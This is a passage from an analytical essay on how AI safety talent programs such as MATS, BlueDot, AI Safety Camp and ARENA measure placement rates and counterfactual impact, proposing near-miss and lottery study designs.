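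The alumni were also rating value, which includes friendship, motivation and contacts. Almost two thirds had met a research collaborator at MATS. Among the doctoral students, Feldon and colleagues found that talking with fellow students, whether about their field or personal matters, didn't predict improvement in research skills. They asked only two yes-or-no questions about each kind of conversation, so they may have missed an effect. Still, when somebody graded the work, contact with more experienced people seemed to make the difference. One MATS alumnus gave a possible reason, saying the most valuable part was absorbing how experienced researchers think, which was "mostly mentorship, but other contact with experienced people fills the same niche".

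AFFINE, a month-long residential seminar on alignment theory, probably relied more openly on peers and free time than any other alignment program. Its organizers believe that good mentors are too few and that following one discourages people from thinking for themselves. They gave the thirty participants an app in which anyone could offer to explain a topic to the others. They also kept required output to a minimum so that people would think about the whole problem rather than rush to finish a small part of it.

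At first, participants didn't believe that nobody would judge their output, and they tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. The seminar went better once the organizers told them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and didn't need to make significant headway on anything within a month. According to the organizers, participants learned mostly from one another, often at a whiteboard. Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, and rated its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6.

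AFFINE was much less self-organized than this suggests. The organizers list 19 mentors, including Richard Ngo, who wrote the Cambridge curriculum, though some mentors stayed only for a while. Mentors gave talks and workshops and met participants one on one. For the next seminar, the organizers want fewer scheduled activities but also plan a clearer curriculum and a specific mentor for each participant.

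There is no evidence yet that the month made anybody better at research. Nobody graded participants' thinking before and after, and the organizers say they can't measure what they were aiming for. They argue that new ideas about the foundations of alignment take longer than a month to show. That may be true, but it is untested, like the argument that cohorts prepare people to learn. The organizers could test it by having outside researchers compare what participants write about the central problem before the seminar and a year after it.

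### The features ranked

The table below ranks features by how well the evidence connects them to research ability, so a feature backed by a randomized trial ranks lower if the trial measured something else, such as jobs. The table leaves out features that mainly keep people enrolled, such as TARA's deposit.

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | What it measured | Can a self-organized cohort supply it? |
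|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular contact with more experienced researchers | Feldon and colleagues, Azoulay and colleagues and Woodcock and colleagues; large differences, no random assignment | Graded research writing; publications and careers; PhDs | Only if it finds a volunteer, who could be just a few years ahead |
| 2 | A long project with an unknown answer | DeChenne-Peters and colleagues; one large comparison, no random assignment | Graded plans for an experiment | Yes, but with nobody to check the question |
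| 3 | Trying a problem before reading the explanation | *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*; 53 studies | Tests of concepts | Yes, where a good explanation exists |
| 4 | Practical assignments that produce a portfolio | Athey and Palikot; randomized trial | Technology jobs | The assignments, but rarely the expert feedback |
| 5 | A mentor who makes introductions | Athey and Palikot; randomized trial | Technology jobs | No |
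| 6 | Strong peers | MATS; ratings from 72 alumni | Opinions | Peers, but without the selection |
| 7 | Free time with little required output | AFFINE; ratings from one seminar | Opinions | Yes, if members can take the time off |

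## How many go on to alignment work

Athey and Palikot judged the Polish programs by how many women found technology jobs. Alignment programs similarly judge themselves by placement rates, the share of former participants who end up in a given kind of work.

The share of participants who go on to alignment work depends heavily on whom a program counts, what work it includes, and what it assumes about people who don't answer its survey. Suppose 20 people join a study group, 10 finish, and 8 of those answer a survey a year later. Among those 8, Tom now writes evaluations for a non-profit, Lena does research alone on a six-month grant, and Priya writes about AI policy for a think tank. An organizer who counts only technical jobs and divides by everyone who joined gets 1 in 20, or 5%, while one who counts all three and divides by the people who answered gets 3 in 8, or 38%.

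Most programs publish too little for readers to know which kind of figure they are giving. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort started. The highest rates appeared in advertising. LASR Labs reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship reported its rate of 70% (58 of 83) only in a donation appeal. Programs that published proper reports tended to have lower rates.

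### BlueDot's 2022 course

The most complete count comes from BlueDot Impact, which followed up its 2022 alignment course, a facilitated cohort on Ngo's curriculum. BlueDot offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants. From the application forms, staff estimated that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In January 2024 they sent out a survey and looked up each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts. They concluded that 123 were working roughly full time on AI safety. BlueDot reports this as 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%.

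Looking everyone up avoids the main weakness of a survey, which is that it misses people who don't reply. Someone with no online presence would probably count as not working in the field, which would make the rate too low. Other choices may make the rate look better than it is. BlueDot didn't track attendance in 2022, so the 342 are people who got an offer, and some may never have come to a session. The 123 people BlueDot calls graduates would include any of them who now work in AI safety. Staff also looked for any work motivated by AI safety, so a job in policy or operations could count as much as a research job.

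Subtracting the 18 from the 123 leaves 105 people who entered the field after applying, assuming that none of the 18 had left. Twenty of them had expressed no interest in an AI safety career when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, although it credits the course with all 20 in the post's conclusion. The other 85 already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans. BlueDot thinks the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them, but it doesn't estimate how much sooner.

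So the course may have redirected up to 6% of the people it accepted, and another 25% were already heading into the field. BlueDot doesn't report how many of the people who stayed out of the field had wanted to join it. If 170 of the 324 newcomers had wanted an AI safety career, half of them got one, along with 13% of the rest. If 280 had wanted one, 30% of them got one, compared with 45% of the rest. The course would look much more impressive in the second case.

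The current headline figure is harder to interpret. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but it doesn't define an impactful role. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be at least 2,500 people, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the whole field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones in 2025. The 25% therefore can't mean that a quarter of everyone BlueDot has trained went into alignment work. Some alumni studied biosecurity, and others may not count as graduates because they didn't finish.

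### The MATS alumni who did not answer

The 2024 survey in which MATS alumni rated their peers and mentors also asked about their current work. It covered programs from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the combined figure, 78%, first. One respondent was working on making AI more capable.

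Only 72 people answered, a response rate of 46%, so there must have been about 157 alumni. The placement rate for all of them is

rate = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × *q*

where *r* is the response rate, *p* is the rate among people who answered, and *q* is the rate among people who didn't. Here *r* = 0.46 and *p* = 0.78, which gives 0.36 + 0.54*q*. If nobody who ignored the survey was in the field, the true rate is 36%. If all of them were, it is 90%. If they were half as likely to be in the field as the people who answered, it is 57%.

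Neither extreme is plausible. Some people ignore surveys because they are busy with the work the survey asks about. But people who have left the field have less reason to help MATS, and some may find the question embarrassing, so the true rate is probably below 78%. MATS could easily narrow the range, since where people work is usually public. It acknowledged that the survey data were incomplete and planned to find out separately where each of its alumni worked.

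The rate also depends heavily on what counts as alignment work. Without the independent researchers, it falls to 49% of those who answered, and the lower bound falls to 23%. Leaving them out would be unfair to people like Lena, who can choose and test a question without an employer. But the category also includes people who work alone because nobody has hired them. One of the MATS alumni had applied for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

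Some of the jobs alumni described are hard to categorize. One person was a postdoc on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time, and another was doing a project at AI Safety Camp, a different training program. Job offers are easier to define and give a lower figure. In the survey, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. That suggests about a third of respondents had found a job by applying for one since MATS.

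MATS now reports a slightly higher rate. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, it said that it had trained 446 people and that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In another announcement, MATS limits the 80% to people who graduated before 2025, which seems sensible because recent graduates have had little time to find work. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in a comment on the Thomas-Walters audit that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis. Until MATS publishes it, the 2024 survey remains the better documented source.

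The 2025 alumni survey doesn't settle how many MATS alumni go on to alignment work. *Where do MATS alumni go?* lists 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort as working at AI safety organizations, but summarizes the same results as "50–80%+". In the most recent cohort, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a frontier lab, one of the companies building the most advanced models. Unless the two categories overlap almost completely, the responses were miscoded. The survey is more useful on how MATS helped people. Thirty-two respondents said it improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it strengthened their résumé, 24 cited professional connections and 21 cited a reference from a mentor. A self-organized cohort can try to provide the skills and some connections among members, but it can do little to provide a stronger résumé or a mentor's reference.

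*Where do AI safety fellows go*, an outside count by Clay, has similar gaps. Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in nine fellowships, including MATS and several on AI governance, and found about 80% still working in AI safety. Clay judged quickly and subjectively what counted as AI safety work, and describes the result as directional. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because they include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have moved to unrelated careers are less likely to do so. If everyone missing had left the field, the rate would be between 27% and 40%.

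### Publications after AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into project teams, which work with a research mentor for a few weeks and then write up their findings. It is a lighter and cheaper mentored research program than MATS. The organizers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research (2024), which used a survey and its own search of participants' records.

Of the 249 participants, 24 (about 10%) replied to the survey. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. The camp was therefore pivotal for 17% of those who replied, or for 1.6% of all participants if it was pivotal for no one who didn't reply.

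Arb Research looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. It found 21 (21%) who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that grew directly out of it. It then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published anyway. That left eight (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

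From this, Arb Research estimates with 70% confidence that 5–10% of participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise would not have. That range is too narrow. With 8 successes among 101 people, chance alone gives a 70% interval of about 5% to 11% and a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. The estimate also depends on guesses about what each of the eight would have done without the camp, and the range leaves almost no room for errors in those guesses. The conclusion may still be about right, but the true figure could easily be 3% or 12%.

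The assessment is less independent than it looks, because the camp's organizers paid for it and a co-founder of Arb Research is one of the people who credited the camp with bringing them into the field. The assessment discloses both facts. Still, Arb Research published the 1.6% figure alongside the favorable ones, which few programs do.

Publishing a paper is in some ways a better measure than having a job, because it shows that someone completed a piece of research and an outsider can check it. But it misses engineers who help with other people's research, and Arb Research counted work on AI generally, not just on safety. A much larger number, 67 of the 101, had written something about AI or AI safety, including blog posts.

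### ARENA on the last day

On the last day of ARENA's eighth round, six of the 26 people who had finished the course (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, so it could not have helped them get those jobs.

Six more people were in a hiring process, two of them because of contacts they made at ARENA or at the London office where it takes place. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had been hired. Of the rest, eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one was moving towards work where AI safety and biosecurity overlap.

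Counts from earlier rounds have the same problem. ARENA reported eight participants with confirmed offers at the end of its fifth round and four at the end of its sixth, but both counts include people who would continue work they were already doing. The drop could just mean that ARENA admitted fewer people who already had jobs.

A survey on the last day is far too early to show that ARENA fails to help people find work. Hiring takes months, and people often do another program first. Clay found seven people who had gone directly between ARENA and MATS. A survey 18 months later would be much more informative, with the six who already had offers reported separately.

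### The rates side by side

| Program | Selection and help | Who is counted | What counts | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 76% of applicants; discussion leaders | Everyone offered a place | Roughly full-time AI safety work, about two years later | 36% |
| MATS, first four programs | Selective; research mentors | The 46% of alumni who answered | Alignment job or internship, or independent research | 78% (36–90% for all alumni) |
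| AI Safety Camp, camps 4 to 6 | Research mentors, online | 101 participants tracked by Arb Research | First publication on AI after the camp | 21% (8% without people who had research experience) |
| ARENA, eighth round | 5–6% of applicants; teaching assistants | 26 who finished | Confirmed full-time AI safety job on the last day | 23% (0% without offers made before the course) |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable enough to rank the programs. BlueDot's participants had about two years to find work before they were counted, and ARENA's had none. MATS counts people working independently on a grant, whom ARENA would leave out. BlueDot's 36% matches the lower bound for MATS only by coincidence. BlueDot looked for all of its participants, while the MATS lower bound counts everyone who didn't reply as not working in alignment.

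Adding up the programs' numbers would also be wrong, because some people attend more than one. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and nine had gone directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp. Someone who took the BlueDot course in 2022, joined AI Safety Camp, and then got into MATS could be accurately counted as a success by all three programs, though the field would have gained only one researcher.

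### Certificates and jobs

Most alignment courses end with a certificate, and members of open study groups may hope that one will help them get hired. Online courses offer a good way to test this because so many people complete them. An experiment on Coursera, a large provider of such courses, included more than 800,000 people who had earned a certificate, most of them in developing countries. Researchers reminded a random half to add the certificate to their LinkedIn profile and made this easier to do.

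The researchers could follow the careers of about 37,000 of these people on LinkedIn for 8 to 12 months. Of those who got no reminder, 17.3% reported a new job. The reminders raised this by one percentage point (95% interval about 0.1 to 1.9). They also raised the share reporting a new technology or management job by 1.2 points, from 12.7%. Those jobs were closer to what the courses taught.

The benefit went mainly to people with poor job prospects. In the third of the sample least likely to find a job, the share with new jobs rose from 11% by about 1.3 percentage points. In the third most likely to find one, it rose from about 32% by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between these two increases is uncertain, but a separate test also suggests that weaker candidates benefit more. When the researchers had résumés scored out of 100 with and without a certificate, the certificate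 added 15 to 20 points to weak résumés and almost nothing to strong ones.

The reminders led only about 28 more people in every thousand to post a certificate, yet about 10 more in every thousand reported a new job. If posting the certificate were the only cause, it would have brought a job to more than a third of the extra people who posted one, which is hard to believe. The reminders may have led people to update their profiles more generally, and the researchers looked for new jobs on those profiles. They checked for this and found that both groups' profiles were about equally long. When they counted only jobs that began at least four months after the reminder, the effect was 6 in every thousand, and chance could just about explain it. A placement rate taken from LinkedIn has a similar weakness, because it partly measures who keeps their profile up to date.

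Everyone in the experiment had already finished a course, so the trial tested the value of showing a certificate, not of taking the course. It suggests that certificates help least for the kind of people ARENA and MATS admit, who already have strong résumés. A certificate might help someone in an open group who has no degree or experience, but only if the employer recognizes the name on it, and a self-organized cohort doesn't have a well-known name. The alignment employers MATS interviewed care much more about references from people they trust than about certificates.

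Teaching people how to look for work may be worth more. *LinkedIn(to) Job Opportunities* reports a randomized trial in which training job seekers to join and use LinkedIn raised employment at the end of the program by 7 percentage points, and the gain lasted at least a year. The evidence suggests they used the site to learn about employers. A study group could spend one meeting on which organizations hire beginners, what they ask for, and which mentored programs are open. Neither trial involved research jobs, though, and jobs in alignment are scarce, so helping one applicant may only mean another misses out.

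### What a self-organized cohort could count

There is almost no data on what jobs people take after self-organized cohorts. Ninell's account of the Berkeley group covers members' plans and projects, but not their later work. BlueDot invites emails about standout participants when a course ends, but these leave out everyone else and come too early to show where people end up working.

An organizer could collect better data for free. At the first meeting, members would write down what they do now, what they plan to do, and whether they have already applied for alignment jobs or programs. They would also agree to be looked up 18 months later. The organizer would then count everyone who came to that meeting, separating technical jobs, other AI safety jobs, independent research and further training. The total would include anyone the organizer couldn't find, listed as unknown, so that readers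 could work out a lower and an upper bound, as with the MATS survey.

An organizer would learn little from the results of a single group. If 5% of members eventually do alignment work, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of producing nobody (0.95²⁰) and a 26% chance of producing two or more. The organizer could easily conclude from the first outcome that the format fails, or from the second that it works. Across 20 such groups, or 400 people, the same rate would put about 20 people in the field, with a 95% interval for the rate of roughly 3% to 8%.

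## Whether the cohort caused the outcome

Suppose an organizer looks up 400 former members of study groups and finds that 20 of them do alignment work. Some of the 20 would have done so without joining a group, so the count doesn't show how much the groups achieved.

The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to them without the program. What the field gains depends on employers too. Take Tom, who joined a study group and now writes evaluations for a non-profit. He might have found the job anyway, by working through the notebooks alone. Or he might not have, but the non-profit would have hired another applicant who was just as good. Either way, alignment research has no more people than it would have had without the group. For all the placements together,

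gain to the field = people placed × share who would not have got there otherwise × share of their posts that nobody equally good would have filled

If 40% of the 20 people hired would not have been hired without the group, and half of their employers had no equally good alternative candidate, the gain is 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4 people, or 1% of the 400 who joined.

This formula slightly understates a cohort's value. It leaves out the benefit of getting people into the field sooner and the effort employers save when a selective program has already screened their applicants. The person who lost out to Tom may also do something useful elsewhere.

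Hardly anyone has studied what employers would have done without the people they hired from these programs. In her 2026 audit of 17 AI safety talent programs, Laura Thomas-Walters found that the closest attempt came from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, which reported that 15 of its headhunting placements were people the employer had not otherwise been considering. Employers could easily provide more of this evidence if, whenever they hired from a program, they recorded who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the person they hired hadn't applied.

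### What the programs have published

Thomas-Walters evaluates programs for a living and had no stake in any of the 17, which included BlueDot Impact, ARENA, MATS and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison group, whether by following up rejected applicants, matching participants with similar outsiders, or drawing lots for places. Two gave a survey response rate, and another gave a full cost per outcome, including overheads.

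The audit covered only public documents, so some programs may know more than they have published. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, was not among the 17 programs audited, but it responded to the audit by publishing an assessment with a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

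Programs that discuss the counterfactual at all ask participants to estimate it. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it pools the two answers, and "possibly" is a natural choice for anyone who can't rule out that MATS was necessary. A tenth of the alumni reported that MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% reported one to six months. *Where do MATS alumni go?* sensibly treats such answers as an upper bound on the program's impact.

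People also find it hard to say what they would have done instead. In summer 2023, half of the MATS participants said they might have spent the summer doing independent research. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, only 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor. The two surveys covered different participants and worded the option differently, but a gap this large suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

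### Why keen applicants make a program look good

In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month for the most recent group. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most important finding in the MATS report, because people who would do research unpaid are the most likely to enter the field on their own.

A program that has no effect on its participants could still truthfully advertise a 45% placement rate. It might admit 30 highly committed people, who each have an 80% chance of entering alignment work on their own, and 70 others, who each have a 30% chance. On average, 24 + 21 = 45 of the 100 would enter the field.

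The 30% figure doesn't show that MATS is such a program. Someone might attend unpaid because the program offers much more than they could get alone, and people can easily say afterwards that they would have come without the money. The figure shows that MATS attracts very motivated people, but not what would have become of them without the program.

The Polish trial of mentoring for women seeking technology jobs makes it possible to separate motivation and ability from the effect of the program. Besides the pairs of applicants who entered the mentors' lotteries, Athey and Palikot followed the 468 eligible applicants whom no mentor had picked. About a year after applying, 52% of the mentored women had technology jobs, compared with 43% of those who had lost the lottery and 19% of those nobody had picked. (These figures leave out women who gave only the year in which they started a job. With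 them included, the effect of mentoring is 15 points instead of 9.)

A program that compared its participants with everyone it turned down would have claimed a benefit of 33 points (52 − 19). Mentoring caused 9 of those points, and the other 24 came from the mentors' skill at picking women who were likely to succeed. None of the 17 programs has published even this inflated comparison.

### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

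A program can get better evidence of its effect without a lottery. Selective programs already score their applicants, reject most of them, and know how to contact them. Thomas-Walters proposes using these records in a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. If the cutoff is 70, an applicant with 71 points gets a place and one with 69 doesn't, but ratings of juniors are so noisy that another reader might have reversed the two. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a later difference between them comes from the admission decision.

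The steps are as follows:

1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Publishing this choice in advance, with a date on it, prevents a program from switching to a more flattering measure later.
2. Collect the original scores of everyone who applied, including those who didn't get in.
3. Look up what each person does now, from public profiles and publications. Whoever does this shouldn't know who was admitted.
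4. Plot the share of people in the field against their score. Fit one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones. The gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimated effect.
5. Check that nobody pushed favorites over the line. An unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff would be a warning sign, and so would a sudden jump there in something the program can't have caused, such as the share who already had a doctorate.

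Suppose the cutoff is 70 and applicants' scores are spread evenly from 30 to 90. Among rejected applicants, the share who reach the field rises steadily from 10% at a score of 30 to 30% just below the cutoff. Among admitted applicants, it rises from 42% at the cutoff to 52% at a score of 90. The averages are 20% and 47%, so someone who compared only these would credit the program with 27 percentage points. The gap at the cutoff is 42 − 30 = 12 percentage points, and the other 15 are there because the admitted applicants were stronger.

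Admissions seldom follow scores exactly. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, three special routes took people into the final stage of selection for summer 2026 although they hadn't cleared the score bar. When some people below a cutoff get in and some above it don't, the gap between the lines is too small, and the analyst corrects it by dividing:

effect = jump in the share working in the field / jump in the share admitted

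If 85% of people just above the cutoff get in and 5% of those just below it do, the admission rates differ by 80 percentage points. If 46% of everyone just above the cutoff and 30% of everyone just below it reach the field, those rates differ by 16 points. The effect of getting in is then 16/80, or 20 percentage points.

A study of MATS would need a different cutoff. The MATS score only determines who reaches the final stage, where about 600 people compete for about 120 offers, so scoring just above the cutoff probably adds little to anyone's chance of a place. A more useful study would compare the lowest-ranked person each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked person that mentor turned down.

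Rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, had applied to MATS before. Rejected applicants who get in on a later attempt have to stay in the near-miss group, because excluding them would remove its most determined members. The comparison then measures the effect of getting in now instead of having to reapply or go elsewhere. A funder of one program wants to know this effect, but it understates the combined effect of all the programs.

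The method also measures the effect only for people near the cutoff. Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good objected that the course exists mostly for its best three participants, from whom the organizers expect more than from the other twelve combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. That is plausible for whether they get hired, but less so for what they do later. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS, and a comparison of borderline applicants could easily miss an effect like that. Thomas-Walters accepts that the method is better suited to deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than to deciding whether a program should exist.

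Applicants gave their details to get a place, so programs should ask for their consent before using the data for research. A checkbox on the application form would be enough for future rounds.

### How many people this takes

The main obstacle is the small size of the programs. Suppose 30% of near-miss applicants reach the field, and 50% of those just above the cutoff do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

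n = 7.84 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.5 − 0.3)² = 90 people

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 limits the risk of missing a real effect. Smaller effects need far more people, because the difference between the two rates is squared:

| In the field without the program | In the field with it | People per group, if the groups are alike | People per group, if scores still matter |
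|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 90 | 360 |
| 30% | 45% | 160 | 640 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 | 1,400 |

The third column applies when everyone in the comparison is so close to the cutoff that their scores make no difference. With a wider range of scores, the analyst has to fit lines, as in the example above. Because people with higher scores are the ones who get places, separating the effect of the program from the effect of the score takes about four times as many people if the scores are evenly spread.

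ARENA admits around 30 people per round. If ten of them are close enough to the cutoff to count, it would need nine rounds to reach 90 such people, and its curriculum would have changed by then. A single round would show almost nothing. If five of the ten people just above the cutoff and three of the ten just below it reached the field, the 95% interval for the effect would run from −22 to +62 points. In the discussion after the audit, a funder's employee worried that people would read such a result as proof that the program doesn't work. Publishing the whole interval would make clear that the result doesn't prove this.

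MATS might reach 90 in one or two rounds, but most programs would have to pool their records. To pool them, an analyst can subtract each program's cutoff from its scores, so that zero means "just admitted" in every program. The pooled result would be an average, so it could hide one program that works well among several that do nothing.

### Near misses in science and business

Researchers have used this method on competitions that resemble fellowship admissions. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch program that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. In each competition, every winner scores higher than every loser, and the paper compares the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

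The narrow winners were more likely than the narrow losers to later win a larger mid-career grant (26% versus 10%) and to be full professors 10 to 16 years after the competition (28% versus 19%). But the grant did not measurably increase their publications, citations or h-index, which combines the two.

The same could happen in alignment, where a well-known program might get people hired without making them more capable. Job counts alone wouldn't show whether the program made people more capable, so a study should also count publications or have outsiders grade people's work.

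Part of the gap arose because losing discouraged people. Only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at the same rate per application, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. A near-miss comparison therefore measures the benefit of getting in plus any harm that rejection does. An alignment program whose rejections discourage capable applicants would look more effective than it is. Bol and colleagues suggest telling losers how close they came, which would cost a program nothing.

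The Dutch result seems unusually large. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeated the analysis with 14 funding programs in Europe and Canada and nearly 110,000 applications. Overall, 26% of people who won an early grant won a later one, compared with 15% of those who didn't win early. Among people close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the researchers put the chance that the grant had no benefit at about 9%. Selection explained about three quarters of the raw gap. Most of these programs had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated one, which makes the comparison less clean than the Dutch one.

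This replication also explains an earlier finding that narrow losers go on to publish better work than narrow winners. The earlier study included only people who applied again, and the losers with the strongest records were probably the most likely to do so. An alignment program would make the same mistake if it followed up only the rejected applicants who reapplied.

The closest parallel to a training program is a business accelerator, which takes in a group of start-ups for a fixed period. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) studied Start-Up Chile, which gave each company about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. Three to five judges scored each application without knowing each other's scores, and the top 100 or so usually got in. About a fifth of the companies that then entered a pitching contest won a place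 in a smaller "entrepreneurship school". Its members had half-hour monthly meetings with staff, peers and industry experts to set goals and report on them. They also met important visitors, and the program advertised their companies.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that money and office space alone helped companies to raise funds, grow or survive. Adding the school to the money and space roughly tripled the average capital that companies raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled their average staff from 0.9 employees to 1.8.

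The evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that a free room does little and regular meetings about goals do a lot. Ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of joining the accelerator by only about 16 percentage points, because many companies declined or got in by other routes. Estimating the effect of joining therefore means dividing by 0.16, which makes the estimate about six times as uncertain, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit. Only 59 companies attended the school, and being chosen for it may have impressed investors regardless of what the companies learned there. Volunteers who copy the monthly meetings can't give members that kind of endorsement.

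The study also shows why public records are better than surveys for this purpose. The researchers could look up every applicant on LinkedIn, Facebook and a database of investments, but only 9% answered their survey.

### Objections from MATS

Kidd, who had defended MATS's data in the discussion of the audit, also objected to the kind of study the audit calls for, partly because MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. This is a reasonable aim, and a near-miss study can test whether MATS achieves it. Suppose 60% of the people admitted are in the field after one year and 80% after three, while the near-miss applicants reach 40% and 80%. A study that looked only at the third year would find no difference, but one that recorded when each person started work would find that MATS had helped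 many of them start sooner. Athey and Palikot recorded this month by month, and found that mentored women began getting jobs during the program, while women on the online course mostly got theirs after it had ended.

Kidd also wrote that the funder Coefficient Giving had carried out several very detailed investigations of MATS, and might evaluate it better than independent evaluators who don't know the field well. Coefficient Giving hasn't published these investigations. Other commenters replied that choosing good grants differs from measuring a program's effect, and that publication would let applicants and other programs learn from the results. Kidd later agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, but said that people with the necessary expertise are very hard to hire. The private investigations may well be good, but outsiders can't check whether they compared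 MATS participants with anyone else.

The strongest objection is to admitting people by lottery. A commenter suggested choosing at random among the best applicants for one round. Kidd answered that advanced AI may be only a few years away, so admitting slightly weaker people now could do serious harm, mainly by wasting the best mentors' time. Mentors volunteer, want to choose their own participants, and are harder to replace than participants. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

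Thomas-Walters replied that a near-miss study of past rounds avoids all of these problems because it doesn't change anyone's admission. It also wouldn't require a long wait, since people who applied to MATS in 2022 or 2023 have already had several years to find work. Kidd has described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options, and a good comparison group needs people like that.

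A lottery may also do less harm than Kidd fears. In Poland, mentors chose both candidates, so none had to work with someone they hadn't picked. Athey and Palikot asked 160 mentors to do this and 151 agreed. The nine who refused didn't want to put effort into choosing people they might not get to mentor. MATS mentors are probably more particular, and some fellows may be much better than the runner-up. But if a mentor can't tell which of two applicants is better, choosing between them at random does little harm.

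Kidd asked what MATS would gain from such a lottery beyond a comparison with other uses of the money. MATS might learn whom it helps. In Poland, mentors who had managed people picked women with weaker prospects and raised the share working in technology by about 26 percentage points, while the other mentors had no measurable effect. MATS deliberately selects the strongest applicants, which may be the best way to produce good research but may also mean choosing the people who need the program least.

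Near-miss studies are easier to abuse than lotteries. One commenter pointed out that MATS could analyze its own records privately and share them only if the result was favorable. Publishing the analysis plan first would make this harder, especially if outsiders look up the outcomes.

### Groups that turn nobody away

A self-organized cohort has no admission scores or rejected applicants, so it can't estimate its effect by comparing people on either side of a cutoff. But it can still find a comparison group if it has more people than seats or lets some people start later than others.

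The online course in the Polish trial is a good model because it did little screening, asking applicants only to confirm that they met the requirements. The first 100 to apply got a guaranteed place, and a lottery decided who among the next 425 would get in. An open study group could do the same with fewer people, by guaranteeing places to its organizers and their friends and drawing lots for the rest. People who lose the draw should still get the reading list, so that comparing them with the winners shows what the meetings add to studying the same material alone.

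An organizer who doesn't want to turn anyone away can use a lottery to decide who starts now and who starts in four months. The comparison lasts only until the second group begins, which is too soon to count how many people found jobs. The organizer could instead count how many people in each half have by then run their own experiment or applied to a mentored program. A longer wait would allow a better comparison, but many of those waiting would join another group or lose interest.

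Poor attendance is a bigger problem for open groups than for selective ones. The analysis has to include everyone who won a place, even those who never come, because people who attend are keener than those who don't. If half the winners stay away, a true effect of 20 points shrinks to 10, and the number of people needed in each arm of the trial rises from 90 to about 350. An organizer can avoid most of this problem by holding an open first meeting and drawing lots only among those who attend.

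With 40 people at that meeting, the organizer could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 points, so groups would have to combine their results. Nine such groups would have 360 people, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points. They should draw lots within each city instead of deciding by lot which cities start first, because members of one group share a leader and tend to succeed or fail together, so comparing whole groups takes more people. Even with a slight similarity (a correlation of 0.05 between members), comparing groups of ten takes about 45% more. BlueDot already asks organizers of independent groups to send in their results, so it would be well placed to run the draw for all of them.

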